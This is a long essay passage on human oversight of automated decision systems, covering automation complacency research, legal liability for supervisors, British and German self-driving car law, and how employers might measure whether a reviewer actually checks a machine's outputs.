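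Green also objects that oversight policies protect the officials who choose the technology. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that assesses job seekers, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" that a person reviews. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the police, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. It was a detective and a commanding officer who faced discipline, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put the system into use.

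Elish's moral crumple zone describes who takes the blame after an accident. The sceptics add that having a human to blame, or to present as a safeguard, can help a bad system win approval.

### When a machine can do without a watcher

As a system becomes more reliable, the person monitoring it tends to become more complacent and less willing to contradict it, which some philosophers call the control problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified part of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than people, but then ask a person to judge whether the machine has done it properly.

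If nobody can cure this tendency, deployers can only choose which machines to use and for what. A deployer can leave a machine without routine supervision once it does a defined task substantially better than a skilled person. Drivers, for example, do not need to check each gear change in an automatic car. When a machine falls short of that standard and its mistakes could be serious, the deployer should give it only the parts of the task that it does almost perfectly and have a person do the rest, so that she is working and not just watching.

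An obviously unreliable tool can sometimes be safer than a fairly good one, because people who often see it fail keep checking it. A parole officer, for example, might keep checking a rough risk score against her own assessment. The danger comes when the developer improves the tool and its users relax before it is reliable enough to use without checks.

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for injuries under a national no-fault scheme, divided a task in this way when it designed new claims software in 2018. The software draws on 12 million past claims and can accept a simple claim, such as one for stitches after a cut, but it cannot decline one. It refers incomplete or complicated claims to an employee. Its most likely serious mistake is therefore to pay someone who is not entitled to the money, and no injured person loses treatment because a supervisor missed a wrong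 refusal by the software. Employees may still come to treat a referral as a sign that something is wrong with a claim, so the design does not rule out automation bias.

Performing better than a human is not always a demanding standard. In a contest to predict US Supreme Court rulings, software was wrong 25 per cent of the time and still beat a group of 83 legal experts, who were wrong about 40 per cent of the time. A regulator would also need to limit how often the machine may fail and how much harm each failure may do.

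That standard also doesn't establish whether a supervisor improves the result. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 100,000 outputs. An attentive supervisor catches 90 of them but wrongly rejects one in every thousand correct outputs, which adds about 100 new mistakes and raises the total to about 110. She is still worth having if the mistakes she catches would have killed people and the ones she adds cause only short delays.

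### Justifying the supervision before using the system

Green would put the burden of proof on the government agency that wants to use an algorithm for an important decision. Before using it, the agency would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and the supervision it proposes. Green wants neither to reject algorithms altogether nor to let them run without human oversight.

The agency would first ask whether any safeguard could make the use acceptable. Many campaigners say none could for facial recognition by the police. If a safeguard could, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous, open testing. Green would give a trustworthy algorithm most of the work where a decision follows fixed rules. Where a decision needs a great deal of judgement and the algorithm is poor, he would have people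 decide without it. In intermediate cases, he would keep the decision with people unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them.

Those experiments would first test members of the public in a laboratory, then the officials who would use the system. The agency would have to keep monitoring how officials work with it afterwards, since a short experiment cannot reproduce months of boredom. Before using the system, the agency would also have to publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

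This would be slow and expensive, which is partly why Green confines it to high-stakes decisions. It would help with complacency because an agency could no longer presume that supervision works. The agency would need evidence before relying on it, and the people who approved the system would have put their reasons on record.

### What the person is there to do

An agency cannot test whether a supervisor succeeds until it has decided what purpose she serves. The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) find in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers seldom decide this. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they notice a weakness in the machine and add a person with the matching strength, but overlook how the machine will change what the person does.

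They identify nine roles that a person in the loop might play. Complacency prevents a person from fulfilling some of these roles but doesn't affect others, as the table shows for seven of them.

| Role | What the person needs | Effect of complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Power to change the result | She corrects little or nothing |
| Taking over when the system breaks down | A way to stop or replace it | Small if a clear alarm calls her; severe if she must notice the fault herself |
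| Giving reasons for the decision | Insight into how the system reached it | She can only invent reasons afterwards |
| Respecting the dignity of the person affected | On most accounts, real attention to the case | The respect is only apparent |
| Taking responsibility | Power, information, judgement and time | Others can still blame her |
| Slowing the process down | Time spent on each case | The delay shrinks as she speeds up |
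| Keeping a human job | Her presence | None |

A law that requires "human oversight" without naming a role lets a deployer comply by appointing a person who does only the easiest of these jobs. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the role, or to require those who design or use the system to specify it. A company that gave an honest and well-defended account might face lighter regulation, while one that refused might face a fine or a court's presumption of bad faith. Few companies would admit that they employ someone to take the blame, so a duty to name the role might make the practice harder to hide.

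Crootof and colleagues, unlike Green, take no general position on whether people can oversee algorithms, but one of their examples suggests that even poor oversight may reduce errors. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. The system accused people, charged them and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case.

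If the two groups of cases were similar, the reviewers prevented many false accusations. But the state did not assign cases at random, so the reviewers may have seen different kinds of cases. A process that wrongly accuses people of fraud 44% of the time is also not safe enough to use. A sceptic could concede that the reviewers were useful and still say that their presence should not have persuaded anyone to approve the system.

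### Cars that need nobody to watch the road

Britain has written a version of this view into its law on self-driving cars. The reasoning comes from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland respectively. They recommended that a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe even when the person inside is not monitoring the road, the vehicle or how it drives (vLex, *The Law Commissions' Joint Report*). That person may have to respond to a clear and timely signal to take over, which the commissions called a transition demand.

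Monitoring means looking for trouble without a prompt, and complacency makes people worse at it. Responding to a demand to take over driving is much easier, because the person only has to be awake, nearby and able to drive. Under an earlier proposal by the commissions, reproduced in the Urban Transport Group's *UTG response to Law Commission consultation*, the demand would cut off any film or other unrelated screen use, alert the user by sight, sound and touch, and leave her enough time to understand the traffic around her.

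Parliament adopted the distinction in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under the Act, the person in the driving seat of a car that is driving itself is a "user-in-charge", who is in a position to control the vehicle "but is not controlling it". This wording departs from the power view, on which someone who can take control already has it.

Under this definition, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Adapting road safety to autonomous vehicles* lists dangerous driving, careless driving, speeding and running red lights among the offences covered by the commissions' proposed immunity, while duties such as arranging insurance stay with her. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that an "authorised self-driving entity" becomes responsible for how the car drives. This entity will be listed in a public register.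 If the car can make whole journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also oversee it. PACTS (2024), a British road-safety body, describes the operator's task as overseeing everything except the driving.

A transition demand gives the user-in-charge a set period in which to take control. Her immunity ends with that period, and she can then be prosecuted for how the car drives. Under *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the part of the Act on offences, if she takes over, she is not liable for something the car did earlier unless her own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. For example, if the car hands over while drifting out of its lane, she is not liable for the drift, but she could commit an offence by steering carelessly afterwards.

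Because a user may sleep through the alarm, the car must also be able to handle an unanswered demand safely, for instance by stopping. The law thus relies on the user's response more for convenience than for safety.

The Act does much less about the cars in which complacency has killed people. A Tesla on Autopilot would not count as self-driving, so its driver would remain liable. A consistent sceptic of human vigilance would ask why the law lets a car steer itself on condition that its driver pays constant attention. Parliament has in effect compromised by letting manufacturers go on selling driver assistance, but without the new immunity for drivers.

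### The German driver who may look away

Germany has had a slightly different rule since 2017. Section 1b of its Road Traffic Act lets the driver of a highly automated car turn away from the traffic and the controls, but she must stay alert enough to take over without delay. She must take over when the system prompts her, and also when she recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using it no longer exist. She is still legally the driver while the car steers.

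Suppose such a car enters thick fog, where its system is not meant to operate, and a fault prevents it from sounding an alarm. The German driver may be at fault if she keeps reading her email, while a user-in-charge under the British scheme keeps her immunity if she has received no transition demand. The German rule therefore gives drivers a second chance to prevent an accident when the car does not detect its own failure. But it requires some of the vigilance that the driver was told she could give up, and courts must decide what should have been obvious to someone who was allowed to look away.

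For vehicles with no driver, Germany moved closer to the British approach in 2021. A "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but responds to the vehicle's alerts and need not watch it continuously.

German drivers have been able to use the 2017 rule since 2022, when Mercedes-Benz began selling a system that drives in slow motorway traffic. British drivers will not have the immunity until ministers bring it into force and authorise a car. The section that defines a user-in-charge did not come into force when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law in May 2024, and the officially published Act carries a notice that it contains provisions not yet in force. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, and to allow pilots of driverless taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026.

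### Petrov and the rare catastrophe

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov reported a false alarm, although he could not be certain. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar also showed nothing, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have fired if he had reported an attack.

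Critics of the sceptical view can argue that a regulator who ignored human vigilance might have seen no need for Petrov. A system's average error rate is a poor guide to the one error that could start a war, and a person may recognise that an output makes no sense in a situation the system's designers never foresaw. Crootof and colleagues include this kind of backstop among their nine roles.

But Petrov was in a very different position from a complacent supervisor. A siren had alerted him, he had evidence from a source other than the satellites, and he had good reason to doubt a new machine. After years of correct warnings, he might have found it harder to disbelieve this one. His example supports giving a person an alarm, independent evidence and a real decision to make, all of which the sceptics would allow. It is weak evidence that someone monitoring a screen would notice an error that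 sets off no alarm.

Companies might dismiss useful supervisors if the law gives no credit for having them. Lawmakers can prevent this by requiring a supervisor without relaxing any other requirement in return. Regulators treat seat belts this way. They require manufacturers to fit them but do not accept weaker brakes in exchange.

Where even one error would be intolerable, sceptics may advise keeping the machine out of the decision. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Automation Bias*, Güneysu (2024) expects automation bias to defeat most of the supervision that states propose, and therefore suggests strict restraints on these weapons or a ban. Under such a policy, people also lose whatever good the machine might have done, including lives that an imperfect system would have saved.

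### When a person is owed a human decision

Another objection is that treating people as data to be processed fails to respect them, however good the program is. A family that loses its benefits may reasonably feel wronged if no human considered its case, even if the program was right. Some Europeans describe a human in the loop as a fundamental right.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument. In the first, a human presence makes a decision more humane in itself. In the second, the person matters because of what she does, such as taking account of unusual circumstances or giving someone a chance to reply. A complacent reviewer clearly fails the second test. She seems to fail the first too, since signing a letter without opening the file shows the family no more respect than leaving the decision to the program would.

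The sceptics can therefore accept that people are sometimes owed a human decision, while denying that a person approving a machine's recommendations reliably provides one. An official could hear the family and decide before seeing any recommendation, or the law could keep the program out of such decisions. Offering human review afterwards is cheaper, but Green points out that people must then ask for help after the harm has begun, and many will not know that they can.

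This reply works, but it limits the view to rules that exist to prevent harm, such as those about brakes or drug doses. Under those rules, a regulator can replace human vigilance with anything that prevents the harm better. A regulator can't do this when a rule entitles someone to a human judgement. If officials are slower and make more mistakes than the program, lawmakers have to decide openly whether the human judgement is worth the delays and extra mistakes.

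### The company's missing safeguard

In the case of the woman who approved outputs for six months, the sceptics would look first at the company's decision to use the system. Any wrong output could take effect if one bored person failed to notice it. On this view, the company never had an adequate safeguard, even on the first day, when she was reading every page. She may have been negligent, but a finding against her would not explain why anyone had allowed the system to run with only her to catch its errors.

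The company could not defend itself by pointing to her record of approvals. Even if somebody had properly verified every output, six months without an error would be weaker evidence than it seems. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If she handled 200 outputs on each of 125 working days, *n* is 25,000. The system could still be getting about one output in 8,300 wrong, or roughly one every two months. This estimate also assumes that the cases do not change.

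What the company should have done depends on what the system was for. A lender could let the software accept applications within set limits and have its officers decide every refusal. A hospital could have a radiologist read each X-ray before the software shows its own finding. An army that could find no safeguard except an operator's constant attention should not have used the system to propose targets.

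Before selling a system, the provider would have to show how often and how badly it fails when nobody is watching. If the system sometimes needs a person, it would have to alert her clearly, give her time to understand the situation and move to a safe state if she does not respond. The deployer would have to record what the person's job is, provide evidence that people in her position can do it, and name the manager who decided that the system was fit to use.

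The supervisor's own duties would become narrower but easier to enforce. She would have to stay fit to respond, answer the system's requests and properly decide the cases it refers to her. She would be at fault for ignoring an alarm, but not merely for missing a silent error among thousands of correct outputs, because finding such errors would no longer be her legal duty.

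## Whether complacency is a fault or a predictable effect of the task

On the power view, the supervisor who stopped reading failed in a duty. Supporters of the arrangement view, and the sceptics, see her lapse as something planners should expect and allow for. Both descriptions can be true. Insurers can predict roughly how many drivers will crash while drunk next year, and each of those drivers will still be at fault. Whether the supervisor is to blame depends on whether people in her position can keep checking if they try, and on how much checking anyone could reasonably ask of them. Since the early 1990s psychologists have studied how such people behave, mostly by testing students and pilots on simulators.

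### Twenty minutes with a steady machine

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to spot any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with changing reliability.

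The decline therefore took minutes, whereas our supervisor's took months. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Parasuraman and Manzey also linked complacency to competing tasks in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

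Aviation incidents fit this account. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes a study by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents that crews and controllers reported to a confidential American safety scheme between 1986 and 1992. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because another task distracted the person. Over-reliance on automation was a separate and less frequent reason. Some people who look complacent may therefore be busy with another necessary task.

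These experiments suggest that the woman who approved outputs for six months should have caught the error, because she had only one task and enough time for it. However, nobody in the experiments watched a machine for that long, and other research suggests that too little work also impairs attention.

Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when work is light. Someone who has spent an hour on an undemanding screen would then have less attention available when something goes wrong than someone who has been moderately busy. Many psychologists instead picture attention as a limited pool shared among tasks, so that an easy job leaves a supervisor plenty in reserve for a sudden problem. Young and Stanton offer their proposal to explain why too little work can harm performance at least as much as too much, but it needs more direct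 testing. If they are right, an employer who removes a supervisor's other duties so that she can concentrate may make her worse at noticing errors.

Researchers have also blamed the monitoring task itself. In *Mission Impossible?*, Leachman (2015) reports on a study of pilots by Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and Jonathan Schooler of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Their results suggest that the very nature of watching automated instruments makes failure likely. Leachman introduces the study with an airliner that crashed while landing in San Francisco because no one in the cockpit noticed in time that it had slowed to an unsafe speed. The crew's own lives were at stake, so it is unlikely that they missed the problem because they didn't care about the outcome.

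### What people miss when a machine helps them

Poor monitoring might reflect careless people or the effect of automation itself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether automation makes a difference by comparing students who flew a simulator with and without an automated aid. All 80 had to keep a symbol on a moving target and press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events in a little over an hour. For half the students, the aid announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

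The aid did not announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, and students without it missed 0.18. At six other points the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which covered the published version of the study, gives the results as percentages: students missed 41 per cent of unannounced events with the aid and 3 per cent without it, and followed 65 per cent of wrong instructions.

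The students without the aid came from the same pool and hardly missed anything, so general carelessness does not explain the result. A belief that the aid was nearly perfect does not explain it either. The students who relied on the aid guessed that it was about 82 per cent reliable, when its notifications and its instructions were each 94 per cent reliable.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. That feeling is closer to what a court would call fault, because a person who thinks checking the instruments is the computer's job has misunderstood her own job. But the students reported the feeling after the session, and some may have been explaining to themselves why they had stopped looking.

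The aid still improved overall performance, with students responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events when they had it and about 84 when they didn't. An employer could reasonably introduce such an aid knowing it would cause some errors that people would not otherwise have made. If one of those errors hurts somebody, it would be odd to treat it purely as the operator's failing, since the employer accepted that risk in return for better overall results.

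Professional pilots also follow false warnings. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the aircraft's alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flights, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway, although they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Gawron describes an experiment by Riley in which a third of pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing.

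The pilots in the engine-fire test knew the right rule but did not apply it. A prosecutor therefore cannot prove that a supervisor was aware of over-relying when she approved an output just by showing that she had passed her training on over-reliance. Her own account may not settle the matter either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that were not there. A supervisor may likewise sincerely believe that she checked the page when she did not.

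### The first failure after a perfect record

In Skitka's experiment the aid failed repeatedly, so students had chances to learn from its mistakes. Our supervisor had no such chances, because she saw her first wrong output after six months of correct ones. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tested a short version of this situation. Participants diagnosed problems in a simulated process-control system, and the aid advised them perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, it disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another. A control group never had an aid.

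While the aid worked, it made people faster and more accurate and lightened their workload. When it disappeared, they took longer and were somewhat less accurate. When it gave wrong advice, accuracy fell much further. Wickens and colleagues attribute the milder effect of losing the aid to complacency and the larger effect of wrong advice to automation bias.

Both groups had used an aid that worked perfectly until it failed, so they had equal reason to relax. How much harm followed depended on how the aid failed. Two equally inattentive supervisors could therefore cause very different amounts of harm if one's system goes blank and the other's displays a plausible mistake. If the law punishes only the supervisor whose lapse caused harm, much of the difference in their treatment is due to luck. Most countries accept this in negligence law because its main purpose is to decide who pays for an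 injury. It is harder to accept in a disciplinary hearing about how well each supervisor did her job.

These experiments date from 1993 to 2015, and the machines in them mostly monitored gauges or diagnosed faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias with newer AI systems too, and checking their output may take more effort. Skitka's students could check the machine by glancing at an instrument elsewhere on the screen that was always right. An official whose software summarises a 60-page benefits file has to open the file to check the summary, and the file may not contain anything as reliable. She would probably check less often than the students did, though this is an inference from the older results.

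### Whether some people could do better

Blaming people for complacency makes sense only if it is at least partly voluntary, and people vary in how prone they are to it. Gawron recounts an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire measuring their potential for complacency, then monitored an automated system while doing two manual tasks. High scorers did worse at both monitoring and steering by hand. They were also more prone to boredom and reported more everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs.

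The variation between people shows that the task alone does not determine how well they do. Those who did badly did not necessarily choose to, because nobody chooses to be easily bored. An employer could use a questionnaire on proneness to boredom when selecting supervisors, so whoever did the hiring is partly responsible for a bad match.

A sense of responsibility seems more within a person's control. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But when the experimenters tried to make pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly. Feeling accountable may not cause pilots to check their instruments, since conscientious pilots may tend to do both. The study therefore gives only limited support to the hope that the threat of blame will keep supervisors attentive.

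The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Training may still reduce some errors, since Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who had learned about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions, though they missed just as many unannounced events. A supervisor can therefore reduce some of her errors, but a warning in her induction course does not make every later lapse her fault.

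### Missing a failure does not prove complacency

The word "complacent" implies fault. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes a 2000 objection by Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki. They thought it undesirable to call behaviour complacent because this blames the operator for failing to detect something when poor design may be the cause.

Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can look everywhere at once. Suppose a security guard has ten screens and watches each for six seconds a minute, in strict rotation. An intruder crosses one screen in five seconds. The guard will see him only if he looks at that screen during the crossing, which happens about 18 per cent of the time. He will miss about four out of five intruders even though he never stops watching, and someone who studied only the misses would think he wasn't paying attention.

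The guard was complacent only if he looked at the screen less often than the best feasible plan required. Most of the experiments above did not test for this, because they counted the failures people detected rather than how often people looked. The comparison with people who had no aid, or a less steady one, makes reduced checking a likely explanation for missed failures, but it does not establish how much checking would have been right.

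*Nothing Can Go Wrong* quotes a definition from the American incident-reporting scheme, in which complacency rests on an "unjustified assumption" that the system is in a satisfactory state. After thousands of correct outputs, that assumption may be justified.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The model scores each way of dividing attention, so people's actual monitoring can be compared with the best possible strategy. In earlier experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently by this measure. But they became more efficient with time, whereas complacent people should have drifted further from the best strategy. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt that complacency caused their poor monitoring.

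Such a result depends on the costs the modeller assumes, and safety can still fall, because an efficient monitor can miss things. Even so, it is a reason to be careful with accident statistics. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 per cent of them. Aerossurance points out that this figure is informative only if investigators did not use the phrase as a convenient label.

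### When a check is worth its cost

In the flight-simulation model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was, but that result is specific to the tasks modelled. In general, how much checking is worthwhile depends on how often the machine is wrong.

Let *p* be the system's error rate, *q* the chance that a check catches an error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking an output pays when

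*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose each wrong decision by a lender's software costs £5,000. An officer who reads the file catches 80 per cent of errors, and her time costs £10 per file. If the software is wrong 1 per cent of the time, reading a file saves £40 on average, so it is worth the £10. If the software is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, reading saves only £4, and the lender loses £6 on each file she reads. Reading breaks even at an error rate of 0.25 per cent, or one error in 400 decisions.

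She could also glance at each file. Suppose a glance costs £1 and catches 30 per cent of errors.

| Error rate | Net gain per file from reading | Net gain per file from a glance | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £30 | £14 | Read |
| 0.1% | −£6 | £0.50 | Glance |
| 0.01% | −£9.60 | −£0.85 | Neither |

If the software improves from the top row to the middle one, a sensible officer will stop reading and start glancing. Her approval times will shorten, and she will miss more of the errors that remain. An inspector with only her log could not tell her apart from a complacent colleague who glances out of boredom. Participants who checked AI-graded tests in the workshops of Faas, Kerstan and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they chose to concentrate on borderline grades and likely mistakes.

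The same calculation applies to our supervisor. Using the earlier figures, if she had seen 25,000 outputs without an error, we could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below about 0.012 per cent. At that rate, reading a file would save at most 48 pence. Reading would be worth £10 only if a wrong output cost more than about £104,000. That is a good reason for a small lender to let her skim, but not for a hospital or an army.

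She couldn't have made this calculation, though, because it assumes that someone had verified all 25,000 outputs. Her own evidence came only from the early months, when she was still reading them. After she stopped, correct outputs and unnoticed errors looked the same to her. If the provider updated the software in the fourth month, she could learn little about the new version from the earlier record.

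The formula also leaves out that reading a file, besides possibly catching an error in it, provides evidence of whether the error rate has changed. Some careful reading can therefore be worthwhile even where, by the formula, no particular file is worth reading. A supervisor who reads one output in 20 thoroughly may be doing her job better than one who skims them all.

### From the sum to negligence

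In a 1947 negligence case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on whether the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the injury. Judges rarely put figures into the formula, but many legal systems weigh the same factors.

If the calculation is right, a supervisor is not careless for skipping a check that costs more than it saves, even when that check would have caught the error. A claimant would have to show that a reasonable person would have checked more, and a missed error alone does not prove this.

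However, people seldom count the right losses when they make this calculation. In a 2012 paper discussed by Aerossurance, safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones describes an operator who weighs the easier shift she gets from monitoring less against the perceived risk that the automation will fail. The operator benefits from the easier shift, but someone else may suffer the loss. A supervisor who skims because it suits her has not made the calculation that negligence law requires, which counts the harm to everyone.

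The supervisor's employer may also have forbidden her to judge for herself whether reading every page is worthwhile. If she has been told to read every page, other people will rely on her to do so. The lender may have dropped a second check, or the provider may have released an update early, because a person was reading the outputs. If she then privately decides to glance at the pages instead, the process becomes less safe than anyone else believes. She would have a much better defence if she had told her manager that reading everything no longer seemed worthwhile and he had agreed, because the organisation would then have knowingly accepted the risk.

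Innes-Jones would replace the word "complacency" with two more exact descriptions: not perceiving a risk, and perceiving it but tolerating it. This corresponds roughly to the difference between negligence and recklessness. In May 2015 a group of British track workers narrowly escaped being hit by a train near Doncaster as they walked back to their site after lunch. They had walked the other way earlier without arranging for the trains to stop, and nothing had happened, so they assumed they could safely do the same on the way back. All of them agreed afterwards that complacency was a factor, but a court would need to know whether they had thought about the trains and gone ahead, or had stopped thinking about them.

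### A right that does not depend on the error rate

Suppose a lender decides 10,000 applications with software that is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, so about ten decisions are wrong. If its officers read every file, they will catch eight of these errors and save £40,000, but the reading will cost £100,000. The lender would not be careless to skip it.

An applicant who is among the ten may still have a complaint. If data-protection law or a contract entitles her to a decision in which a person was genuinely involved, nothing in that entitlement makes it lapse when the software becomes good enough. The sum adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a small saving on thousands of other files can outweigh a serious loss to her. Rights to individual consideration exist partly to prevent this. They also protect interests that the sum leaves out, such as the chance to have someone listen to an explanation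 that does not fit the form.

The lender can resolve part of the difficulty by calculating the value of review separately for different groups of applicants, because a low average error rate can hide a group for whom the software works badly. If the software is wrong about 2 per cent of applicants with income from abroad, reading one of their files saves £80 on average, well above the £10 it costs. A supervisor who only glances at each file because the overall record is excellent will fail these applicants in particular. A lender that knows where the errors are concentrated can direct her attention there.

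Some loan applicants will have ordinary files, and reading them will never prevent enough harm to justify the effort. If these applicants have a legal right to human consideration, the lender has to pay for it or persuade lawmakers to change the law. The supervisor who skimmed their files may not have been negligent, but the lender still broke the law if it told them that a person had decided. Both can be true because negligence depends on whether someone took enough care to avoid harm, while the right to a human decision applies even when the decision is correct.

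No such right is at stake when a person supervises a machine that sorts parcels or mixes paint. In those cases, the calculation is a fair guide to how much supervision to require, if it allows for what people learn from checks.

### Approving everything and interrupting more

AI coding agents write code and run commands on a computer. Programmers who use them can often either approve each action in advance or let the agent work until they stop it. A programmer might at first approve each of the agent's 100 actions a day and interrupt it twice a day. Six months later, she might let it run without asking for approval and interrupt it six times a day. She may seem to have given up supervising because she no longer approves each action, but the additional interruptions suggest that she supervises more closely than before.

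A supervisor who abolishes 100 approval requests has moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Whether this is complacency depends on what she catches. If she used to approve nearly all of the requests without thinking, she has lost little. She may now follow the work as a whole, much as experienced managers supervise staff, and step in when it takes a wrong turn that she could not have seen from a single command.

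The number of interruptions alone doesn't show how well the supervisor catches mistakes. She may interrupt more because she has given the agent harder work or because it makes more mistakes, and she could still be catching a smaller share of them than before. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of the finished work and count the errors she missed. Comparing that count with one from her first month would be fair only if the tasks were similar.

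The loss from each kind of action matters too. If the agent edits a file and the programmer can restore the old version in a few seconds, *L* is small and checking the edit beforehand is hardly worthwhile. But interrupting the agent a minute after it deletes a customer database is useless. A programmer who stops requiring approval for edits but still requires it for deletions has a good reason for the change. If she drops both requirements because nothing has gone wrong so far, she is complacent in the ordinary sense, even if she often interrupts the agent.

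### How much blame the evidence supports

The experiments support a good deal of leniency toward a supervisor who misses a single error, because very few people would meet a standard that allowed none. All but one of the students who had the aid in Skitka's study followed at least one wrong instruction, and nearly every pilot who received the false fire warning acted on it.

Courts sometimes set a standard that everyone occasionally fails to meet. A driver who looks away for a second and hits a cyclist will usually have to compensate him, even though every driver has done the same. This is tolerable because an insurer normally pays and because the cyclist should not have to bear the loss. A supervisor's employer generally pays for her negligence at work, so the same standard may be acceptable for compensation. Using it to justify dismissing or prosecuting her is much less fair, because those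 penalties fall on her personally and imply that she behaved worse than others would have.

This evidence is a weaker excuse for a settled habit. Participants in these studies made their errors in sessions that lasted minutes or hours, with other tasks to do or a persuasive false message in front of them. For weeks, our supervisor approved pages she had barely read, though she had time to read them and nothing else competing for her attention. Psychologists can explain why she began to skim, but they have not shown that a person in her position could skim for weeks without noticing, or that she could not have told her manager once she noticed. The case for blaming her depends on evidence that she noticed. Without it, the fairest conclusion is that she fell short of what her job required in a way that most people would find hard to avoid.

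The research that helps excuse a complacent supervisor makes it harder for her employer to avoid liability. A person is usually liable in negligence only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable, and evidence that the supervisor's lapse is normal also makes it easier to foresee. An employer in 1990 could have said that it had no reason to expect a trained and conscientious employee to stop looking. Parasuraman and colleagues published their results in 1993, so an employer that relies on one person's attention today needs a different defence.

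## Whether engagement can be proved and maintained

An employer sued over a missed error might say that its supervisor was paying attention and made an honest mistake. It would have trouble proving this from an approval log, because the log would look much the same if she had approved the output without reading it. Some logs prove even less. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an approval step may record only that someone clicked, when neither the person nor the click could change the action that followed.

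A claimant who says that the supervisor was not paying attention has the same problem. If the law requires engagement, someone has to be able to measure it. The requirement would also be unfair if supervisors could not meet it, so it matters whether employers can do anything to help them keep checking.

### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
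| Time per decision | That she had too little time to read the page | She may spend a long time on something else; an average hides the cases she skipped |
| Override rate | That she sometimes disagrees with the machine | Careful review and random clicking can produce the same figure |
| Eye and head tracking | Where she was looking | She may look at something without taking it in |
| Written reasons | That she can connect the decision to the facts of the case | She may use stock phrases or think of reasons afterwards |
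| Seeded errors | What share of known errors she catches | The errors may be easier than real ones, or easy to recognise as tests |

Short review times are good evidence of neglect. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, which isn't enough time to read a medical file. But a supervisor who takes four minutes may spend three of them on the phone, so long review times are weak evidence of care.

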